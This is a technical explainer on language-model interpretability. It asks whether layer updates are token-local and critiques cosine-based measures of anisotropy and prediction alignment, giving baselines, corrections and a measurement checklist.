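# Are layer updates in language models concentrated along a tokenwise direction, and can layers be treated as token-local?

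## What a layer adds to each token, and three meanings of "token-local"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and holds one vector of numbers for each token. The network is a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to every token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

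What a layer adds at one position may depend only on the vector already there, or also on the rest of the text. This matters for interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute, because many of its tools deal with one position at a time. The logit lens takes the vector at one position in a middle layer and computes the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped there. A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the model's own vectors to change its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder breaks a single vector into a sum of simpler features. Explanations of a layer that rely on these tools are much more reliable if the layer treats each token more or less separately.

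Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, reported that the vector a layer adds at a position is almost parallel to a prediction made from that position's own vector. Whether a layer can therefore be treated as "token-local" depends on what the term means. It has at least three meanings, which are easy to confuse.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

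The hidden state, written $h$, is the vector a model holds at one token position after a given layer. Before the first layer, the vector is the token's embedding, which comes from a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Some models add a second vector that encodes the position. In *Pythia*, a family of open models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released for this kind of research, the smallest model has 6 layers and 512 numbers in each hidden state, and the largest has 36 layers and 5,120 numbers.

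The sequence of hidden states at one position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel. Each component of the model reads from the stream and adds its result back, and that result stays in the stream unless a later component removes it. Write $h_i$ for the state that enters a layer at position $i$, and $h'_i$ for the state that leaves it. The layer update is the difference:

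$$\Delta_i = h'_i - h_i$$

Above the first layer, $h_i$ represents more than the token at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues believe that some of the stream's dimensions are often dedicated to information about other tokens. By the middle of the stack, the state at the word "it" may contain a good deal of information about the noun that "it" refers to.

The residual addition also does not make the model linear. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* considers a researcher who adds a vector $v$ to a hidden state at an intermediate layer. Every later layer receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly, so the resulting change in the final state is neither $v$ nor a simple function of $v$. The note concludes that experiments must show whether steering vectors and the logit lens work, because the architecture does not guarantee it.

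### Which steps read other positions

Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer, or block, contains attention, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and normalisation steps.

Attention consists of several heads that run side by side. At position $i$, a head computes a query vector from the state at $i$ and compares it with a key vector from each position $j$ up to and including $i$. A function called softmax turns the comparison scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one. The head then adds up transformed copies of the states it has read:

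$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, n_j$$

where $n_j$ is the normalised state at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ do the mixing across positions, while the product $W_O W_V$ acts on each vector by itself. Elhage and colleagues put the separation this way in order to show that a head's basic action is to move information from one token's stream into another's.

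One term in the sum has $j = i$, so a head also reads its own position. Even that term depends on the other tokens, because the weights must sum to one and $\alpha_{ii}$ therefore falls when an earlier position's score rises. The only exception is the first token of a text. It has no earlier positions to read, so its weight on itself is exactly one, and what the layer adds there depends only on the state at that position.

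The MLP, or feedforward network, multiplies a vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. It uses the same weights at every position but processes each position's vector separately. Layer normalisation rescales a vector using the mean and standard deviation of that vector's own entries. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) warn that the name is confusing because the step applies to a single token's vector, not a whole layer. They also conclude that attention is the only component of the block whose input includes other tokens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, makes the same distinction between attention heads and the MLP.

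### Serial and parallel blocks

It does not follow that the MLP's contribution to a layer update is independent of the other tokens. In the standard design the two components run in series. Attention goes first, the model adds its output $a_i$ (the sum over all heads) to the stream, and the MLP reads the result:

$$\Delta_i = a_i + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_i + a_i)\big)$$

with LN for layer normalisation. The second $a_i$, inside the brackets, is how other tokens get into the MLP. Change an earlier word while $h_i$ stays the same, and the attention output changes, and so does everything the MLP computes from it.

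Some models run the two side by side instead. In a parallel block the MLP reads only the state that entered the layer:

$$\Delta_i = a_i + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_i)\big)$$

The design was chosen for speed. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explain in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that it saves a round of communication between processors, and they cite a 15% throughput gain reported for an earlier codebase. Biderman and colleagues then used it for every Pythia model, despite the usual advice to avoid it below 6 billion parameters, and found that their models still matched others of the same size.

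The parallel layout makes token-locality easier to measure because the MLP term is an exact function of $h_i$. Subtracting the MLP's output on the incoming state from the layer update leaves the attention output. In a serial block, the same subtraction leaves the attention output plus the change it caused in the MLP's output, and the two are hard to separate. Four of the seven models that Yoo measured are Pythia models, which use the parallel layout, so the layout bears on how far those results carry over to serial transformers. In both layouts, the MLP receives context from earlier layers, because from the second layer onwards $h_i$ contains what earlier attention layers wrote into it.

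Mamba, a state-space model that Yoo also tested, has no attention. Each layer instead keeps a running memory that it updates and reads at each token, so earlier tokens still affect what the layer adds at later ones.

### Three meanings of "token-local"

A layer, or a part of one, is *local by computation* if it computes its output at a position without reading any other position. One can check this from the model's code, without data. Layer normalisation and the MLP are local in this sense, but attention is not. The answer can depend on which input one considers. The MLP in a serial block is local with respect to its own input, but not with respect to the state that entered the block. The corresponding quantity is the cross-token effect, the part of an update that changes when other positions change and this position's incoming state stays fixed. This effect is zero for anything that is local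 by computation.

An update is *local by prediction* if it can be predicted from the hidden state at that position alone, however the model computed it. The predictor is a tokenwise map $T$, a function that estimates $h'_i$ using only $h_i$. This is a statistical property that depends on both the model and the body of text. Yoo's result concerns locality in this sense.

Predictability from the current state is also an empty property without a further condition. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers, two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. The paper also compares 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and finds no two states alike at any layer tested. If every text leaves a distinct state, a table listing the next state for each current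 state would be a tokenwise map with no error. But after the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states in the sample were only 0.001 apart, and a map that relied on such small differences would be useless for text outside the table. So "predictable from the current state" is meaningful only after one has fixed the function class, the family of maps from which $T$ may come, and tested $T$ on text not used to fit it.

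Being local by prediction is a nontrivial property when the function class is narrow, and attention layers sometimes have it. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, replaced whole attention layers with a linear map of each token's own input. They fitted the map by least squares on 256 text samples and chose the layers with the lowest bound on the linear error. With 8 attention layers replaced, Mistral-7B averaged 70.0 on eight benchmarks, against 70.2 intact. With 16 replaced, it averaged 58.8. The 8-layer result is limited evidence that those layers are local by prediction, because a rival method that deletes 8 attention layers still scored 69.4. Much of the accuracy survives because the benchmarks hardly need those layers, and only the rest can be credited to the linear maps. Deleting 16 layers gave 52.9, so at that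 number the linear maps did recover computation that affects the benchmark scores.

Such a replacement is local by computation, even though the component it imitates is not. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), an earlier study that also tried linear replacements for attention, notes that the swap prevents any exchange of context between the layers concerned.

In the third meaning, *local by identity*, the update depends only on which token is at the position, not on its context. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case, a transformer with no layers, which can at best learn which token tends to follow which. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) builds this property into the MLPs of larger models. These MLPs read the token's original embedding instead of the current hidden state, so each vocabulary entry always gets the same output, which can be computed once and stored in a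 table. Attention works as usual, so the layer as a whole is local neither by computation nor by identity. Perplexity on web text, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 22.1, against 19.7 for a conventional model with the same total number of parameters. Some of the gap may arise because the MLPs also run in parallel with attention, but it does suggest that the context in an ordinary MLP's input helps prediction considerably.

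*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) has more direct evidence on ordinary MLPs. Balogh replaced an MLP in GPT-2 Medium with a fitted linear map and measured how much worse the model's predictions became at each token. On one set of Wikipedia articles, 221 vocabulary entries seemed to need the full MLP consistently. On other Wikipedia articles, the increase in loss for the same entries was almost unrelated to the first measurement (correlation 0.04), and on fiction the correlation was slightly negative. The experiment measures prediction loss, not the MLP's output vector, so it does not show how much of that vector depends on context, but it does show that the token alone is a poor guide to what the MLP is doing.

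At the first layer, the incoming state is just the embedding, so a tokenwise map can use only the token (and its position, in models that encode position in the embedding), and locality by prediction becomes the same as locality by identity. The first MLP in a Pythia model reads only that embedding, so it is local by both computation and identity. Even so, perplexity rose by 513% when Balogh replaced the first MLP of Pythia-2.8B with a linear map. Part of the increase may come from the fit, which used only 10,000 tokens. Still, a component that reads only one position can be hard to approximate with a simple tokenwise map purely because it is nonlinear.

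The opposite case, in which an update is local only by prediction, is the most likely to mislead. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook has a sentence about a walk along a pond and the trees along the bank. If a head at "bank" in some middle layer attends to "pond" and copies part of its vector into the stream at "bank", the update is not local by computation, because the head reads another position. It is not local by identity either, because the same head would copy something else in a text about loans. But earlier layers have probably already marked the state at "bank" as meaning land beside water, and the training text contains many banks beside ponds and rivers. A tokenwise map fitted to enough such text can learn what is usually added to this kind of "bank" state, and so predict the copied vector quite well without taking the state at "pond" as input.

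We could expose the difference by replacing the hidden state at "pond" with that of an unrelated word, holding the state at "bank" fixed, and running the layer again. The head would now copy a different vector, but the tokenwise map would return the same prediction because its input has not changed. So a tokenwise map can have a small prediction error on ordinary text even when the layer has a large cross-token effect.

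## Measuring whether layer updates share a direction

Yoo concludes that layer updates are "highly anisotropic", which literally means that the updates of different tokens are concentrated in a few directions. However, most of the evidence comes from comparing each token's update with a prediction for that same token. These predictions could match perfectly even if the layer moved every token in a different direction.

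Papers on the geometry of language models use "anisotropy" and "alignment" for at least three quantities, and a layer can score high on one and zero on another. All three use the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it.

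### Three different cosines

The *pairwise cosine* compares the updates of different tokens at the same layer. The average over all pairs of $n$ tokens is

$$\bar c=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)$$

If the average cosine similarity between pairs of token updates is near 1, the layer moves every token's hidden state in roughly the same direction. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) applied this average to hidden states, and later work adopted it as a definition of anisotropy.

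The average misleads when updates lie along one line but point both ways, because the positive and negative cosines cancel. The eigenvalues of the matrix

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$$

do not have this problem. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the average squared length of the updates along one of $d$ perpendicular directions, where $d$ is the width of the model. One summary is the top eigenvalue's share, $\lambda_1/\sum_k\lambda_k$. Another is the participation ratio:

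$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

If $m$ directions carry equal amounts and the rest carry nothing, the participation ratio is $m$. Subtracting the mean update from every $\Delta_i$ before forming $M$ turns the eigenvalues into variances, which can change the answer completely.

For updates rescaled to length 1 without that subtraction, the participation ratio equals one divided by the average squared cosine over all pairs, including each vector's pair with itself. In small samples, these self-pairs noticeably lower the ratio. A thousand updates in random directions in 1,024 dimensions have a participation ratio of only about 500, so the sample should be several times larger than the number of dimensions.

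The *state cosine*, $\cos(\Delta_i,h_i)$, compares an update with the state that entered the layer at the same position. The layer lengthens the existing state when the cosine is positive and partly cancels it when the cosine is negative.

The *prediction cosine* compares the update with the tokenwise update, the one that a fitted map $T$ predicts from the incoming state:

$$\cos\big(\Delta_i,\;T(h_i)-h_i\big)$$

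This is Yoo's main measure, except that Yoo takes the absolute value.

Four toy layers are enough to show how these differ. Take four tokens whose states are orthogonal unit vectors, and let $c$ be a vector orthogonal to all of them. Assume that $T$ can fit any pattern the states determine.

| Constructed layer | Mean pairwise cosine | Participation ratio | State cosine | Prediction cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
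| Halves every state | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Adds $c$ to every state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds a different new vector to each state, all at right angles | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds $c$ to two states and $-c$ to two, depending on an earlier word | −0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 on average, 1 in absolute value |

The prediction cosine is 1 both for the layer that moves all four tokens in the same direction and for the layer that moves them in four unrelated directions, so a high prediction cosine is no evidence that updates share a direction. Yoo also measures how much of each update lies in the span of the fitted map's leading singular vectors, which are the directions in which the map's output is largest. This doesn't show whether updates share a direction either, because Yoo fits a separate map around each token, and the leading directions can differ between maps.

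The last row shows that taking the absolute value of the cosine can hide a bad prediction. Whether the update is $c$ or $-c$ depends on an earlier word that can't be determined from the state, so the best prediction is zero. A fit to a finite sample will be slightly off and predict, say, $0.05c$. That prediction is one-twentieth of the correct length and has the wrong sign for half the tokens, yet its absolute cosine with both $c$ and $-c$ is 1. Yoo reports signed cosines as an auxiliary check, but they should be the main figure.

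### Measurements on current models

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) comes close to measuring how concentrated updates are across tokens. It measures how many dimensions of a component's output must be kept to recover 99% of the prediction quality lost by deleting that output. Attention outputs needed 39.1% of their dimensions, compared with 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. Attention's share of the update is therefore much more concentrated than the MLP's, but 39% of a vector with 4,096 entries is still about 1,600 directions, far from a single dominant one.

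The concentration of hidden states does not reliably indicate the concentration of updates. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracked the effective rank of the states, another estimate of how many directions are in use, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At what the paper calls the bottleneck layer, attention raised the effective rank by about 5% on average and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. Attention therefore made the states more spread out, even though its output is more concentrated than the MLP's. This is possible because even a narrow update spreads the states if it falls in directions where they previously varied little.

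Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared updates across layers rather than across tokens in sixteen models, and found that the updates of different layers are correlated. Their similarity measure does not change if all the vectors of a layer are rotated together, so two layers could write in entirely different directions and still count as identical. The result is also not evidence about whether two tokens receive similar updates from one layer.

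There is better evidence on the state cosine. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured it in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for the next few layers, and then mostly negative until about the middle of the stack, where it turned positive. Updates also became shorter relative to the state at about that depth. They interpret negative values as erasing features, positive values as strengthening them and zero as writing something new. They also warn that a layer may do several of these at once, in which case the new features do not show up in the cosine. The cosine is therefore a rough guide to what a layer does, and experiments are needed to test whether the model's output depends on the part of the update along the state.

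State cosines are not directly comparable between papers if some use the state before the update and others the state after it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends the method to more models and describes comparing updates with the "resulting" residual state. If that means the state after the update, the cosine is biased upward because that state includes the update. For example, an update at right angles to the incoming state and half its length has a cosine of 0 with the incoming state but 0.45 with the outgoing one.

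### What chance alone produces

The cosine between two independent random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero. Its square averages $1/d$, because a vector's squared cosines with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one and each axis has the same average. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt d$. In 1,024 dimensions this is about 0.03, and nearly all random pairs are within 4 degrees of a right angle.

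A plot of angles can make strong alignment look weak. An angle of 60 degrees is a cosine of 0.5, which is 16 standard deviations above chance. At that angle, a quarter of the vector's squared length lies along the reference, compared with a tenth of one percent expected by chance. Yoo treats angles above 60 degrees between the remainder and the tokenwise update as a sign that the remainder does not lie along the tokenwise direction, but a remainder at 65 or 70 degrees is still strongly aligned compared with a random vector.

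A cosine close to 1 makes the prediction look more accurate than it is. At a cosine of 0.99, the part of the update perpendicular to the prediction is still 14% as long as the update itself, and at 0.96 it is 28%.

The formula $1/\sqrt d$ also assumes that vectors use all dimensions evenly, but vectors in trained models do not. For unrelated vectors with zero mean, the typical cosine is closer to $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, where PR is the participation ratio. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Guda reports participation ratios for hidden states across prompts, after removing the direction of the predicted token. On short questions with tightly controlled wording, the leading group of directions had a participation ratio of about 4. On varied story openings, the states had a participation ratio of 13.6. If these were the vectors being compared, unrelated pairs would typically have cosines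 of about ±0.5 for the short questions and ±0.27 for the story openings, so chance could easily produce a 60-degree angle on the short questions.

Guda found no correlation between the controlled-prompt figure and model width across 18 models, but the ratio rose when the prompts covered more distinct items. A narrow set of texts can therefore make any layer's updates look concentrated.

Measuring the chance level is safer than calculating it. This means pairing each token's update with the prediction for a random token from another text and computing the same cosine. The difference between the matched and shuffled cosines is the part that depends on the token. Ethayarajh made a similar correction by subtracting the average cosine between random words. In Ethayarajh's example, one word's states in different contexts look almost identical if their cosine is 0.95, but if random words have a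 cosine of 0.99, the word's states vary more than those of unrelated words.

### A prediction that ignores the token

Suppose that every update is the same vector $c$ of length 1, plus independent noise of length 0.3 in a random direction:

$$\Delta_i=c+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \|c\|=1,\quad \|\varepsilon_i\|=0.3$$

In a wide model the noise is almost at right angles to $c$, so the length of the update is close to $\sqrt{1+0.09}\approx 1.044$. A map that adds $c$ to every state, whatever the state contains, then has a prediction cosine of

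$$\cos(\Delta_i,c)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.09}}\approx 0.96$$

The map has learned nothing about individual tokens, and its shuffled cosine is also 0.96. The remainder in this example is the noise, which is nearly perpendicular to the prediction. So a constant vector can reproduce the pattern Yoo describes, in which the update is almost parallel to the prediction and the remainder points elsewhere. Yoo's fitted maps may have learned more than a constant, but Yoo reports no baseline of this kind, and without one we cannot tell from the cosine how much the maps learned from each token's state.

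Subtracting the mean update $\mu$ from both vectors gives a *centred* prediction cosine:

$$\cos\big(\Delta_i-\mu,\;T(h_i)-h_i-\mu\big)$$

For the constant map, the second vector is zero and the cosine is undefined. For a map that has learned only a little beyond the constant, the cosine is close to zero. Centring changes the participation ratio just as sharply, from about 1.2, which suggests a single shared direction, to near $d$ when the sample is large enough. Both values are correct, because the updates share a direction but the differences between tokens' updates do not.

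The state cosine has a similar weakness. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found an average cosine of roughly 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8. If all states had the same length, an update along their common mean would have an average cosine of $\sqrt{0.6}\approx 0.77$ with the individual states, even if the layer added the same vector at every token. A second simple baseline for the tokenwise map therefore multiplies every state by one fitted number, which captures any general tendency to lengthen or shorten states.

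### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so a few very large coordinates can determine it. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split it into the contribution of each coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{u_kv_k}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

They applied this to pairs of hidden states in four models of the time and found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the result. In the two layers before XLNet's last, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed about 99% of the average cosine. In GPT-2's final layer, removing three coordinates changed which tokens counted as similar, and the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. But setting those coordinates to zero barely changed GPT-2's predictions.

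A rogue dimension is a coordinate with unusual values across many tokens, while a massive activation is a single very large value at one or a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. The massive values always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues also found 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that are large at many tokens, but none of these had massive activations.

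Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models and traced these values to one early MLP, after which the residual stream carries them unchanged through the middle layers. The values are therefore part of the update only in the layer that writes them and near the end of the stack, where they disappear. In the middle layers, they are part of the state but not of the update. At an affected token there, the huge coordinates make up almost all of the state, so the state cosine depends on little more than how the update changes those few coordinates.

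Affected tokens distort the eigenvalues far more than the mean cosine, because eigenvalues depend on squared length. Suppose 999 updates have length 1 and random directions, and one has length 2,000. That one update accounts for more than 99.9% of the total squared length and brings the participation ratio down to about 1, while the mean pairwise cosine stays close to zero. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) therefore rescales each token's state to the same length before computing participation ratios. Rescaling hardly changed the trends across layers, but it made the estimates for Mistral 7B more stable.

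The first position needs to be analyzed separately. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, found massive activations there whatever the first token was. These seem to occur because the first token can attend only to itself, since forcing a later token to do the same produced them there too. This held in all five models they tested, including Pythia-1B, which Yoo also measured, although the effect was weaker in Mistral 7B. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the large coordinates at the first position mainly to the position encoding, which is the same for every text. A good tokenwise prediction at the first position is also not evidence about later positions, because those attend to other tokens.

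Yoo sampled positions uniformly from texts of at most 192 tokens, so on average at least one in 192 sampled positions would be the first in its text. First positions are too rare to change a mean cosine much, but common enough to dominate any figure that weights tokens by squared norm.

Gahtan and colleagues show how much such choices can affect the result. They summarise how similar a model's states are across its layers, and compare this with the value expected if the updates of different layers were unrelated. In Llama-3.1-8B, the result went from 24% below that value to 41% below it when they left out the first position, whose state was up to 310 times as long as normal. In Gemma-3-12B, it went from 17% above the expected value to at least 27% below it under every correction they tried.

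### What each correction changes

Subtracting the mean removes a shared offset, including a rogue coordinate's large but nearly constant value, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a coordinate that varies widely. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring made cosines match human ratings of word similarity better in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates had exceptionally high variance.

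*Standardising* also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has the same weight. This was the most reliable correction in their comparison. However, it changes what is being measured, because a layer that writes mostly to a few coordinates will no longer appear to do so. It also rescales only the model's own coordinates, so it can miss an outlier direction spread across many of them.

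Removing the leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, does eliminate such directions. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that the result depended heavily on how many components they removed. It is also an odd way to test whether a dominant direction exists, because it deletes that direction first. A sensible approach is to report the result with zero, one and three components removed, so that readers can see if, for example, a prediction cosine falls from 0.98 to 0.4 when one component is removed.

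None of these corrections shows whether the removed part matters to the model, because a direction's importance can't be inferred from its size. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model stopped working. Setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. So the model depends on these values, but as near-constants that carry little information about the text. GPT-2's rogue dimensions also dominate cosines, but GPT-2 hardly depends on them in its final layer.

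Some of the concentration may not come from training. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found anisotropy in models of several kinds of data and also studied it in untrained layers. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to small transformers with random weights and found that the states at the last token contract towards a common direction, which depends only on the random seed. Haim and McNamee, however, found that participation ratios changed across layers quite differently in untrained models than in trained ones. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control, but its result for one measure does not carry over to another.

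Published values for one model are also a poor substitute for measuring another. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six recent models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes that some conclusions about anisotropy depend on brittle measures, and that anisotropy may even be useful to a model.

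Numerical precision can also distort the measurement. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes values in Gemma-3 that exceed the largest number the 16-bit format float16 can hold, and so become infinite. The alternative format bfloat16 can hold these values but has only about two to three significant digits. Between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only multiples of 16, so a layer that adds 5 to a coordinate of 2,600 may appear to add nothing. Yoo used bfloat16 for the two largest Pythia models.

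### A checklist

1. Decide which claim is at stake. Use the pairwise cosine and participation ratio for a shared direction, the state cosine for lengthening or cancelling the state, and the prediction cosine for predictability from the state.
2. Choose varied text and sample several times more tokens than the model has dimensions. Set aside separate texts for testing $T$.
3. Run the model in 32-bit precision where possible, and compute each update before rounding.
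4. Plot the length of states and updates by position and layer. Report the first position and any tokens with massive activations separately.
5. For the remaining tokens, compute the mean pairwise cosine, the top eigenvalue's share and the participation ratio, the last two with and without rescaling each update to length 1. Repeat after subtracting the mean update.
6. Compute signed cosines for each layer and show their distribution. Add the ratio of predicted to true update length, since a cosine does not depend on length.
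7. Compare $T$ with a constant vector and with a single scaling factor, both fitted to the same data as $T$. Report the centred prediction cosine next to the raw one.
8. Shuffle predictions between texts to find the chance level, and do the same with incoming states for the state cosine.
9. List the coordinates that contribute most to each average cosine. Recompute after standardising, and again after removing one and three principal components.
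10. Repeat the measurement on a randomly initialised copy of the model, with more than one seed.

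## Fitting a tokenwise map to a layer

A prediction cosine depends on the tokenwise map as much as on the layer. A researcher chooses the text to fit the map on, the kind of map to allow, and the tokens to score it on. A bad choice of any of these can produce near-perfect scores for a layer whose updates depend heavily on other tokens.

### Collecting and splitting the data

The data are pairs $(h_i, h'_i)$, the states before and after the layer at sampled positions. The sample has to be large compared with the model's width $d$, because a linear map can fit noise. If the updates were random vectors unrelated to the states, a least-squares fit to $n$ tokens would still account for about $d/n$ of their squared length on those tokens. With 8,192 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, that is half, and the map's squared error on new tokens would be about twice that of predicting no update. With ten tokens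 per dimension, the map would account for only 10% of the squared length on the fitted tokens, and its squared error on new tokens would be about 11% higher than that of predicting no update.

This arithmetic assumes independent tokens, but tokens from the same text are not independent. *Jump to Conclusions* therefore used one random position from each sentence, with 9,000 Wikipedia sentences for fitting and 3,000 for validation. Using several positions from each text takes less compute per pair, but each extra pair adds less information.

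The fitting and test tokens should come from different documents. Tokens in the same document share a subject, and their states contain information from many of the same earlier words. If both sets include tokens from the same document, the map can score well on the test tokens by fitting patterns specific to that document.

This effect can be large. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined studies that use a language model's hidden states to predict brain activity in people who are reading. Those studies had assigned sentences to fitting and test sets at random. Under that split, features that encoded only which passage a scan came from and how close together the scans were, with no linguistic content, predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. They accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and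 62.7% in another. Keeping each passage within a single set reversed the ranking of layers, so that the middle layers predicted best instead of the early and late ones.

A document here means a whole article, not a paragraph. The validation split of WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, contains only 60 articles. Yoo drew 2,000 fitting texts and 500 test texts from them but does not mention keeping each article's texts in the same set. Unless Yoo did so, most test texts came from articles that also supplied fitting texts.

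Repeating a fit with new random seeds does not show how much the score depends on the number of tokens and the split. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) reports that a linear map explains 0.67, 0.74 or 0.43 of the variance in one GPT-2 MLP, depending on these two choices. The lowest value comes from cross-validation on contiguous stretches of text. New seeds typically changed Whipp's scores by 0.001 or less.

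### Choosing a function class

Fitting a narrow class of functions tests a specific idea about the layer. A diagonal map can only scale each coordinate. An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect states but can't change their length, and a low-rank map can only output combinations of a few directions. For each class, the table gives the number of free parameters at model width 1,024 and the least-squares solution. The sums run over the fitting tokens, after subtracting the mean state.

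| Function class | Free parameters | Least-squares fit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, $T(h)=h$ | 0 | None needed |
| Diagonal | 1,024 | $a_k=\sum h'_kh_k\,/\sum h_k^2$ for each coordinate $k$ |
| Rank 64 | 126,976 | Reduced-rank regression |
| Orthogonal | 523,776 | $UV^\top$, where $\sum h'h^\top=USV^\top$ is a singular value decomposition |
| Full linear | 1,048,576 | $\left(\sum h'h^\top\right)\left(\sum hh^\top\right)^{-1}$ |
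| MLP with 1,024 hidden units | About 2.1 million | Gradient descent |

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) compared several of these classes in one experiment in *ReplaceMe*. They removed 8 of the 32 blocks of Llama 3 8B and inserted a linear map in their place. The map acted on the output of the last MLP before the gap, while the rest of the residual stream passed through unchanged. Perplexity on predicting a passage's last word was 3.1 for the intact model and 2,217 with the blocks removed and no map inserted. An orthogonal map reduced it to 701, a diagonal map to 89 and a full linear map to 21.

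Shopkhoev and colleagues conclude that scaling matters much more than rotation. That may be specific to their design, because one MLP output has to replace eight blocks and an orthogonal map can't lengthen it. The differences between the maps also depend on the measure. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was between 0.60 and 0.62 with any of the three maps, compared with 0.58 with the blocks simply removed and 0.70 for the intact model.

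Instead of fitting one map to all tokens, a researcher can fit a separate map around each token, using the tokens with the most similar states. Yoo does this and writes the result as $T(h)=A(h)\,h$, where the matrix $A$ varies with the state. The formula alone places no restriction on the layer, because for any two vectors $h$ and $h'$ the matrix

$$A=\frac{h'h^\top}{\|h\|^2}$$

satisfies $Ah=h'$ exactly.

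In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden gives a more elaborate example, freezing a model's attention weights, normalisation factors and gates at the values they take on a given text. This leaves a set of matrices, one for each input token, that reproduce the model's final output vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. But the matrices are inaccurate even for slightly different inputs, so Golden has to recompute them for every text. A local map is evidence that an update is local by prediction only if the researcher estimates the map from tokens other than those whose updates it predicts.

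### Fitting the map

It is safer to fit the update than the next state. For a linear map, this means writing $T(h)=h+Bh+b$ and, with the means subtracted, computing

$$B=\left(\sum_i\Delta_ih_i^\top\right)\left(\sum_ih_ih_i^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

The number $\lambda$ is a ridge penalty, which keeps the entries of $B$ small where the data barely constrain them. With plenty of data and no penalty, fitting the next state gives the same map as fitting the update. With a penalty, a rank limit or too little data, the two maps differ. The map fitted to next states then tends to predict the average state, while the map fitted to updates tends to leave the state roughly unchanged.

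Solving for the linear map exactly matters more than usual because hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. In the input to an early GPT-2 MLP, Whipp found that the largest variance in any direction was about 30 million times the smallest. A linear map trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps explained only about 25% of that MLP's output variance, while the exact solution explained 95%. Gradient descent needed around 50,000 steps to match it, and stopping early would have made the MLP look strongly nonlinear. Balogh avoided the problem by using a singular value decomposition of the inputs and a small penalty, which is also numerically safer than inverting the matrix directly.

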